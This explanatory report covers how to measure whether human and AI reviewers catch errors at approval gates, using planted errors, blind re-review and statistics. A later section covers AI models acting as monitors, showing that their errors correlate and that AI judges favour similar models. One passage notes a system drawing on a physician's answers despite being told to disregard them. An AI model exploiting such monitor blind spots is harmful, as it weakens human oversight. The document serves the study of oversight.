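The amount of evidence a reviewer opens can greatly affect how many errors they catch. *Counting the Bandages*, a 2026 paper on measuring the time that AI saves, reports a test in which an AI reviewer checked drafts that each contained one wrong figure. The reviewer caught none of the errors without looking anything up, 32% with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may behave differently, but any reviewer, human or AI, who opens no evidence can catch only errors that are visible on the first screen.

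**Queue load** helps to explain short review times. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, set separately for each level of risk. Under their proposal, a firm whose queue exceeds the limit must slow the system, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The bank should measure load by the hour or day, because a quarterly average hides surges. Ten officers who share 320 payments a day have 15 minutes for each payment in an eight-hour day. If volume doubles at the end of the month while two officers are away, the remaining eight have six minutes for each payment. When the load leaves too little time for the required checks, auditors can conclude that officers cannot have done them all, though a reasonable load does not show that officers use the time well.

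US law already limits the workload of people who screen cervical smears for signs of cancer. Under the federal rule (eCFR), a supervisor sets each screener's limit based on their measured performance and reassesses it at least every six months. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and the laboratory must not use that maximum as a performance target. New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) has proposed a limit of 80 cervical slides.

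Daily limits on cytology slides rose when machines began assisting screeners. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* describes how the FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day with the first computer-assisted screening device, approved in 2003, and 170 with a rival device five years later. Banks and insurers will also be tempted to raise caseloads when AI prepares each file. If they do, they will need to measure whether reviewers still catch errors at the higher speed.

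**The override rate** is popular because any firm with a log can calculate it, and the FSB's draft advises firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything. But a low rate is ambiguous. Let e be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, m the officer's miss rate, and f the share of sound proposals that the officer wrongly rejects. The override rate is then

e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f

The auditor knows the total but none of the three quantities behind it, so very different gates can produce the same figure.

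| Situation | Proposals that are wrong | Miss rate | Sound proposals rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful officer | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Poor agent, inattentive officer | 15% | 90% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Good agent, officer who rejects at random | 1.5% | 98.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Comparing officers with one another is more useful, provided the bank assigns payments at random so that everyone receives a similar mix. If most officers reject about 30 of every 2,000 payments and one rejects four, the difference is very unlikely to be luck. The other officers may be rejecting sound payments, though, so someone has to review the cases again to find out who is right.

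### Reviewing decided cases again

Auditors can test a review in two ways. One is reperformance, in which they repeat the prescribed checks using the information the officer had. This tests whether the officer followed the procedure, but the auditor will repeat any mistake in the procedure or the information, such as an altered telephone number.

In blind re-review, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI system's answer or the first decision. The sample should include some rejected payments, because a re-reviewer who receives only approved ones knows what the officer decided. Someone also has to remove the agent's summary and any notes from the file. To test error independence, the re-reviewer should collect fresh evidence where possible, for example by looking up the supplier's number in a public register.

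If blind re-reviewers reject many payments that the officers approved, the agent's recommendation may have swayed the officers, or the re-reviewers may have had more time. To distinguish these explanations, the bank could hide the recommendation from officers for a random share of payments, keep the usual time limit, and compare their decisions with those they made after seeing the recommendation. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people, mainly to preserve their skills, and the bank could use the same cases for this test.

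Re-review can be a routine legal duty, as it is for laboratories that screen cervical smears. They must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that their screeners interpret as negative. They select cases at random from the whole caseload and include patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. They must finish the second examination before reporting the results, so it can protect the patients in the sample as well as measure the screeners' performance.

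If a laboratory misses 20 abnormal smears a year, a random 10% sample for re-examination would include only about two of them. The rule therefore also requires checks that draw on later evidence. When a patient turns out to have a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory reviews all her available normal smears from the previous five years. It must also compare its serious findings with biopsy results, and compare each screener's record with the laboratory's overall figures. Similarly, after discovering a fraud, a bank could reopen an officer's earlier approvals for the same supplier. An insurer could reopen similar refusals after an outside physician overturns one.

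The smear rule does less to ensure independence. The second examiner can be a supervisor or an experienced screener in the same laboratory, and the rule allows them to know the first result. It therefore mainly tests competence and attention. Two people trained in the same laboratory may also overlook the same abnormalities.

Auditors often summarise re-reviews by how often the two reviewers agree, which can be very misleading when nearly every case is sound. In Jarmak's example, two graders both pass 85 items out of 100, both fail five, and disagree on ten. They agree on 90%, but because each passes 90% of items, they would agree on 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

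κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is 0.08/0.18, or only about 0.44, even though the graders agree 90% of the time. Two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time, but their kappa is undefined because the agreement expected by chance is also 100%. Even a high kappa shows only that two graders judge alike, and they could be agreeing on wrong answers because they share a mistaken rule.

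Random samples also contain few errors. Jarmak gives the example of 1,000 items, 20 of which are defective. A representative sample of 100 would contain about two defective items, and if a reviewer misses one of them, the measured detection rate drops from 100% to 50%. The auditor can include more suspicious cases and adjust the results for the oversampling, but only if the bank can identify suspicious cases beforehand.

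### Planting known errors

Seeding errors solves the problem of having too few wrong cases to test reviewers on, because the auditor decides how many to include and knows the right answer to each. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies report the share of deliberately flawed AI proposals that their staff override. They cite two US precedents. The Transportation Security Administration adds false images of weapons to airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the tester knows but the laboratory does not.

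The errors for a seeding test at the payment gate are probably best drawn from the agent's own past mistakes and near misses, with new names and dates, because invented errors tend to reflect what the tester finds easy to imagine. Some should be omissions, such as a missing contract amendment that had lowered the price. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI review systems. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions.

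The testers then spread the seeds at random across officers, days and levels of workload. Each seed should arrive through the normal queue with the usual recommendation to release the money. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what reviewers catch under normal workload with what careful evaluators find with enough time, to show how much reviewers miss because of pressure.

The testers should count an error as caught only if the officer stops the payment, because noticing a problem and releasing the money anyway protects no one. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, the experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of cases where the AI system was right. The testers also need to know how many sound payments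 officers stop, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

Seeding mainly measures whether the review works, but a variation can test whether the officers' errors are independent of the agent's. The bank takes 40 forgeries that the agent missed in testing and 40 that it caught, and gives all 80 to officers without the agent's answers. If the officers miss 22 of the first group and 2 of the second, they tend to fail where the agent fails. Because they have not seen its recommendations, the cause must be something else, such as shared files, similar training or forgeries that are hard for anyone to spot. If the officers do equally well on both groups but much worse in real reviews, where they see the agent's recommendation, it is probably influencing them.

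The people who run the test must also be independent. The PCAOB regards testers as less objective if they report to those responsible for the control. Internal audit should therefore choose the seeds and keep the list secret.

### A worked audit of the payment gate

At a hypothetical bank, ten officers approved 20,000 payments last quarter and rejected 300, an override rate of about 1.5%. Internal audit also planted 60 forged payment orders, six per officer, and the officers approved six of the 60.

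The measured miss rate is 10%. With only sixty seeds, the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 4% to 21%. If the bank had set a limit of 5%, this result would not prove that the officers exceed it, but the bank could not claim that they meet it. Under *AS 2201*, auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works.

The auditors would have been satisfied if officers had caught all of 59 seeds, because they could then have said with 95% confidence that the miss rate for errors of that kind was below 5%. If the true miss rate is m, the chance that officers catch all of n seeds is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5% and 59 seeds, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. With 58 seeds it is 5.1%, just above the 5% that 95% confidence allows. If officers miss one seed, the auditors need 93 seeds to support the same claim. Showing that the miss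 rate is below 1% takes 299 seeds without a miss.

These figures describe the officers as a group. An officer who caught all six of their seeds could still have a true miss rate as high as 39%, so the bank should not rank individuals on one quarter's results. It can learn more from the kinds of error the officers missed. Suppose that ten of the 60 forgeries relied on an altered supplier file and that all six misses were among those ten. The officers caught everything else, so telling them to concentrate harder would achieve little. The bank would need to change the procedure so that officers get telephone numbers from another source.

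For the blind re-review, the auditors draw 400 of the 20,000 approvals at random and mix in 100 of the rejections. Experienced staff from another department review all 500 cases using the original documents. They agree with all 100 rejections but conclude that four of the 400 approvals were wrong, mostly because of duplicate invoices and incorrect amounts. The auditors confirm each finding with the customer or supplier, because a re-reviewer who wrongly rejected just 1% of correct payments would produce about four false findings in a sample this size.

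Four in 400 is 1%, which suggests about 200 wrong payments in the quarter, with a 95% interval from about 55 to 510. If the officers rightly stopped about 300 payments and wrongly released about 200, they missed 40% of the real errors, four times their miss rate on the seeds. But the range for that estimate, from about 15% to 63%, overlaps with the range from the seeding test. The auditors therefore extend the sample to 1,600 approvals and find 16 wrong ones in total. The estimate is still 40%, but its range narrows to between 28% and 52% and no longer overlaps with the range from the seeding test.

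The officers are worse at catching real errors than planted ones, probably because internal audit planted forgeries, while most of the real errors were duplicates and wrong amounts. The officers may also have recognised some of the planted errors. The bank would have badly overestimated its officers if it had tested them only with planted errors. The re-review alone would have revealed the wrong payments, but it might not have shown that officers can't detect an altered supplier file, since a sample of 1,600 might not contain one.

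### Objections to planted errors

Seeding takes up reviewers' time with fake cases. If a payment takes ten minutes to examine, 60 seeds take ten hours, while the quarter's 20,300 real payments take almost 3,400. Finding 60 errors by re-reviewing real cases would take auditors much longer. About 500 of the real proposals were wrong, so they would need to re-review roughly 2,400 random cases, which would take 1,200 hours at half an hour each. Seeding is a greater burden at a gate that handles 100 very large payments a quarter, where 60 seeds would make up more than a third of the work. A bank with such a gate could spread the test over several years or re-review every payment.

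Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds. Pistillo and colleagues accept that these tests plausibly overstate how often reviewers catch real errors, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Auditors can reduce the problem by using real past errors, changing the patterns often, and checking that seeds have ordinary reference numbers and arrival times. Afterwards, they can mix seeds with real errors and ask reviewers which were planted. If reviewers guess no better than chance, they probably did not recognise the seeds during the test.

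A bad result is informative even if some officers suspected a test, because officers who miss 30% of planted forgeries while watching for them are unlikely to do better when they aren't. A good result is weaker evidence, since the officers may have been more careful than usual, so the auditors also need the blind re-review. If the possibility of a planted forgery leads officers to check every payment carefully, customers benefit.

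The most serious objection to planting errors is that one could harm a real customer or patient. At the bank, the testers need a block after the officer's review that stops a planted payment even if the officer approves it, and they should test the block before planting anything. A careful officer may also phone the supplier, freeze an account or report a suspected fraud, so the payment order should come from an invented customer or one that has agreed to take part, and the testers have to arrange for someone to answer the supplier's phone. Government investigators have taken similar precautions in undercover tests of research ethics boards, using an invented study with no real patients.

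An insurer must never plant a wrong refusal in a real patient's open request to test its physicians, because the patient could lose days of treatment during the test. It can use invented patients, or old files with the identities changed, and block any letters the system would normally send. It should also leave out test cases when the queue is so long that they would delay urgent requests. A queue that long already shows that the physicians have too little time, so the insurer should add physicians before testing them.

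## Experiments on human reviewers and auditors

A field experiment on pollution auditors in India shows that changing who chooses, pays and re-checks a reviewer can make reviews far more honest. But even honest reviewers can misjudge an AI system's advice. In experiments with doctors, bankers and recruiters, participants with nothing to gain from a wrong decision often accepted bad AI advice and sometimes ignored good advice.

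### Auditors the factory did not choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must have a certified auditor measure their emissions every year. Normally the factory chooses and pays the auditor. As safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while doing one at a textile plant would cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

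Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an audit reform with the state regulator at 473 factories over two years. At about half of the factories, chosen at random, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

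Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at factories outside the reform. Auditors there had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, mostly with readings just under it. The back-checks found 59% of factories above the limit. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

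Better auditors joining the reform cannot explain this result, because audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the factories in the reform.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reform than at the others. The reduction came from the dirtiest factories, whose electricity the regulator was most likely to cut off as punishment. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

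The researchers introduced all parts of the reform together, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. Other data hint at the individual effects of two parts.

| Part of the reform | Evidence of a separate effect | Equivalent for physicians who review an insurer's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | None | The state assigns each case at random |
| Flat fee from a central fund | None; the researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have helped much | Insurers pay into a fund that they do not control |
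| Back-checks | Tentative: after a recent back-check, auditors reported more accurately at factories outside the reform | Blind re-review of a random share of decisions |
| Pay for accuracy | Suggestive: reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began | Higher pay for reviewers whose decisions hold up on re-review |

The parts of the package probably depend on each other. A flat fee gives little protection if the factory can still choose a lenient auditor, and back-checks are weak if lenient auditors win the next contract. This is a reason for caution about US states that assign external medical reviews at random, because they have adopted one part of the package and the rules described earlier do not add pay for accuracy.

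The results are most relevant to outside firms that depend on the organisations they check, such as medical review companies, accreditors and external auditors. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. For example, they suggest that assignments in finance might need to last longer than a year because auditors need time to learn a client's books. They also note that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the scheme ran for longer.

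Two differences limit how far an insurer could copy the Gujarat audits. First, back-checkers could measure the same chimney with the same equipment a few days later, whereas competent physicians can disagree about whether a rehabilitation stay is necessary. A bonus for matching the second opinion would therefore partly reward guessing what the other physician thinks. Second, the factories cut their pollution because a regulator was ready to punish them. More honest reviews of refusals would likewise change an insurer's behaviour only if somebody acted on the results.

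The lesson applies even more narrowly to the payments officer. Gujarat's auditors mostly had a reason to misreport, but the officer may be honest and simply believe a forged invoice, which random assignment would not prevent.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is the best-known test of automation bias in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists in the experiment rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

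Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced group misrated more than half of those mammograms.

These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they do not show how much worse bad advice is than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, covers a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI. The review also finds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that AI explanations do not reliably help and can even increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

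More recent work has tested remedies. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six written cases to 72 physicians trained in AI. The cases came with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could choose whether to consult. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The trial tested a warning system on half of the physicians, who were told how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard benchmark and shown a traffic-light signal and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings.

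Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because a hospital could add such a warning to its software fairly cheaply. But the physicians received both kinds of information together, so we cannot tell from the trial which one helped. The traffic light is also a second AI check, and its value depends on how independent its models' errors are from ChatGPT's. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician will see a reassuring light next to a wrong answer.

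### Deciding before or after seeing the answer

A more direct way to protect reviewers' judgement is to have them decide before they see the AI system's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. One group wrote down their own answers to a case before seeing the system's analysis, and the other saw the analysis first. Both groups could then view a comparison of their opinion and the system's, and discuss it with the system.

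Whether physicians made their own decision before or after seeing the AI's analysis made no significant difference to overall scores. Those who decided first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The trial had the statistical power to detect a difference of about ten points, so it could have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the analysis first scored about nine points higher.

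These results are weak evidence against informational independence, because the researchers did not plant errors and the AI system alone scored just under 90%. A physician who relies on a system that accurate will usually score well. An approver is needed for the cases the system gets wrong, and the trial did not score those separately. It does show that some of the AI's advice was bad. Among physicians who decided first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

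The trial also found that the physician's answers influenced the system's. When the system was given those answers, its own list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it was not, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the physician's input. A bank that wants two separate opinions on a payment therefore has to hide the officer's and the agent's views from each other.

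*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a 2026 experiment, suggests why overall scores are a poor guide to an approver's value. The researchers measured how well people told good cases from bad ones and, separately, how much evidence they needed before saying yes. Participants were cautious about saying yes when they had no recommendation. Recommendations made them readier to say yes but no better at telling the cases apart. Each participant made only 20 decisions, and the researchers call for larger studies.

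A shift like this can look like an improvement because it can raise the share of correct decisions. Take an officer who misses 10% of forgeries and stops 10% of sound payments. If the officer becomes more lenient and stops only 5% of sound payments, with no change in the ability to tell them apart from forgeries, the standard statistical model of such decisions implies that the officer will miss about 18% of forgeries. When 1% of payments are forged, the share of correct decisions rises from 90% to about 95%, even though nearly twice as many forgeries get through.

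Another remedy is to slow reviewers down, for instance by making them write a reason before they can approve. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes such deliberate friction as a way to encourage critical thinking, but says that many of these measures rely on people knowing their own limits. A physician who does not realise that a case is beyond their expertise could write a confident reason for a wrong decision.

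Accountability might also make reviewers more careful. Everett and colleagues paid their physicians a fixed fee, and no real patient depended on the answers, so their trial does not test this. The Gujarat bonus is a closer test, although the auditors there were choosing whether to report honestly rather than trying to spot errors.

### Professionals who overrule the AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a different pattern in lending and hiring. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned a few euros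 depending on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. The rest saw grades from one of two AI models. The "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" model used both, strongly favouring men and mildly favouring Germans. The researchers told this second group which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

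The professionals were equally likely to follow either model. Those working alone tended to favour women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model reversed it and also biased choices against Italians. The warning therefore did not prevent discrimination. This is a poor sign for Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies heavily on such awareness.

Yet the professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when a model's output clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and on average they earned no more with it than without. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, rather than automation bias.

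The Commission has summarised this result in two ways, both easy to misread. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", and EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both summaries are true, because the professionals gave a little weight to each model and much more to other considerations.

In the experiment, the professionals overrode the models partly to suit their own preferences about gender and nationality. A bank whose loan officers disagreed with an AI system in nearly half of such cases therefore couldn't assume that they were examining the system's advice carefully.

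The experiment differs from a real approval gate because the professionals picked one of two strangers for small stakes, whereas a loan officer accepts or rejects a proposal and may have to defend the decision. The researchers also interviewed volunteers from the experiment, who said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. Their answers support the case for organisational independence, at least for reviewers whose job includes protecting people outside the firm.

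### Replacing one of two readers

The experiments so far mostly used invented cases or had small stakes. The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in routine breast-cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it. At least one radiologist still read every woman's mammogram.

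In early results, AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Finding more cancers does not prove that a screening programme misses fewer dangerous ones, so the researchers followed the women to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has found nothing and before the next one is due.

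*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support (roughly 82 in total) and 1.76 with standard double reading (roughly 93). AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers, and double reading detected 73.8%. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

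ecancer reported the interval-cancer result as a 12% reduction, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did so by a narrow margin. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse than double reading at preventing interval cancers, and it may be better.

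This is strong evidence that a screening programme can drop the second radiologist for mammograms that a good AI system classifies as low-risk. It does not show that a programme could drop the remaining radiologist too. The researchers compared whole arrangements, so the evidence also does not show how often that radiologist corrected the AI system. The radiologists could see the system's marks, so they lacked informational independence, but the arrangement still performed at least about as well as two people without AI.

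A bank that requires two officers to sign large payments could run a similar trial, with AI and one officer handling the payments that look safest. An insurer would find the trial harder to copy, because wrong refusals don't come to light the way interval cancers do when women become ill and see a doctor.

### When the system is more accurate than the approver

An approver may also be much less accurate than the AI system. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

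The 21 physicians in the comparison, all generalists, diagnosed 19.9% of the cases, but they could not use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out. They would probably have done better with their usual resources, though it is unclear by how much.

Suppose one of these physicians has to approve the diagnoses of a system that is wrong in 15 cases out of 100. If the physician rejects half of the wrong diagnoses and finds the right one in half of those cases, the review fixes about four errors. If the physician also replaces more than four of the system's 85 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, the review does more harm than good. Staying within that limit is hard for someone who would get most of these cases wrong alone.

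Trials suggest that combining physicians with AI is difficult. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 physicians access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians gained little from access, scoring 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Everett and colleagues used the same cases with a system designed for collaboration and got better results, but their physicians still did no better than the AI alone.

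An approver who is no better than the AI system at reasoning from the file can still improve a decision by knowing or finding out facts unavailable to the system. Simulated cases give approvers little chance to do this, because someone has already collected the facts and recorded them correctly. A physician who telephones the stroke patient might learn about a fall that the hospital record omits. An officer who calls a supplier on an independently obtained number can discover a fraud that no analysis of the bank's files would reveal.

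A less accurate approver can also help if a mistaken rejection does little damage. An officer who wrongly holds a sound payment for an hour only delays it, and the customer can still get the money sent that day. A physician who can only overturn an insurer's refusals may cost the insurer money but cannot deny anybody care. Approval is hardest to justify when the file is complete, the system reasons better than the approver, and a rejection replaces the system's answer with the approver's. A hospital would then probably do better to send disagreements to a specialist.

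### Whether people can do the job at all

In an influential 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight functions the policies assign to them. In Green's view, requiring oversight anyway makes flawed algorithms look acceptable and helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green proposed that agencies be required to show that their form of human oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and that the public be able to review the evidence.

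Much of the evidence since then supports Green. Most of the radiologists' ratings were wrong when the suggestion was wrong, and a discriminatory model influenced bankers and recruiters despite a clear warning. These experiments may overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of their cases. In a real approval process where one proposal in 100 is wrong, approvers have much less reason to stay alert.

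Reviewers can do better under some conditions, so "cannot" is too strong. Very experienced radiologists resisted a wrong suggestion almost half the time, and physicians performed better when software flagged doubtful answers. The Gujarat auditors became much more truthful within two years when their incentives changed. These results suggest that reviewers' performance depends heavily on how an organisation selects, pays and informs them. They also strengthen Green's practical proposal, because an organisation can only know how well its own arrangement works by testing it.

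*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight concentrate on the person using the AI system, when it also matters whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. Better reviewers would not fully answer this objection. An insurer's physician might pass every seeding test and still sign a letter that gives the stroke patient no usable reason for the refusal. The patient would then have little to say in an appeal if the physician got the case wrong.

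## Tests of AI systems as second reviewers

When an AI agent proposes more payments than people can review, a bank can use a second AI system as the first or only reviewer. Tests show that two AI systems often make the same mistakes, and that using systems from different developers usually helps only a little. An AI reviewer can still catch errors at volumes too large for people to handle, provided the surrounding software blocks the payments it rejects.

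An AI reviewer can easily have some kinds of independence. It has no bonus or promotion at stake, and the bank can give it the invoice and payment history without the agent's recommendation. Organisational independence depends on who controls the reviewer, and is missing if the engineers who run the agent also write the reviewer's instructions. Error independence is the hardest to achieve.

### How often models make the same mistakes

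Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers need to separate shared errors from shared correct answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models answering questions with four options, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, the figures for 349 models were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same developer shared more wrong answers, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different developers. Tempting wrong options probably explain part of the excess over chance, since they would mislead unrelated test-takers too.

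Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' errors are after adjusting for accuracy. They calculated how often two models would agree if their errors were unrelated, and scored any further agreement much as Cohen's kappa does, with 0 meaning no more agreement than expected. The measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so it distinguishes a near tie from a confident answer. Among 130 models, the more capable ones had more similar errors, even in comparisons between models from different developers.

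Shared errors also distort the verdicts of AI judges. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge, a Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

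A reviewer at an approval gate can only approve or reject, so if two reviewers are both wrong about a forged payment, both have approved it. The bank therefore needs to know how often both fail on the same case. Several studies from 2026 measured this.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI judges from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts a correlation of r among k judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

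k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By this calculation, the nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of equal accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. The panel was barely more accurate than its best member (72.0% against 71.8%).

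By the same measure, Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on this task and two similar ones. The comparison favors people because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so an error that most people shared would have counted as correct.

Kohli's judges included some older models, such as GPT-4o, but Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found similar correlations among newer ones. In a group of 15 that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correlation on a mixed set of questions was 0.53 for pairs from the same developer and 0.46 for other pairs. In a larger test, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), more than twice the share Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs. A few of those problems may have had faulty answer keys, which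 would make every good model look wrong. Even so, a bank that tests its AI checks two at a time could badly underestimate how often they all fail together.

The size of the correlation also depends on the task and the models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in typical groups of human forecasters. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. A bank therefore has to test the pair of systems it plans to use, preferably on its own payments.

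### Which differences reduce shared errors

Two AI reviewers can differ in their developer, training data, instructions, evidence or task. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested the effect of a difference in developer by having pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. They used 15 models from five families. They read each model's verdict from its text and, using two types of simple classifier, from its internal activity.

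In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared how 38 models produce text by running a file-compression program on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Two answers with a similar structure compress better together than apart, so the researchers could measure how alike two models were without knowing the correct answers.

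| Difference between reviewers | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Developer | With one classifier, correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, and the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9% (Gorbett and colleagues) |
| Examples used to train the classifiers | Correlation fell by 0.04 with one classifier and barely changed with the other; shared misses did not change (Gorbett and colleagues) |
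| Wording of the instructions | Almost none (Kohli) |
| Step-by-step reasoning by all judges | Correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 (Kohli) |
| Way of producing text | Panels of five models chosen to differ gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels (Tieman and Markou) |
| Evidence or task | Not tested in these studies |

Choosing a second model from a different developer did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted, because the models' own error rates mattered about as much as the correlation between their errors. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across model pairs and datasets. If the available models all make fairly similar errors, a bank may gain more by choosing the most accurate reviewer than by switching developers, although in theory a reviewer with unrelated errors can be more useful than a more accurate one.

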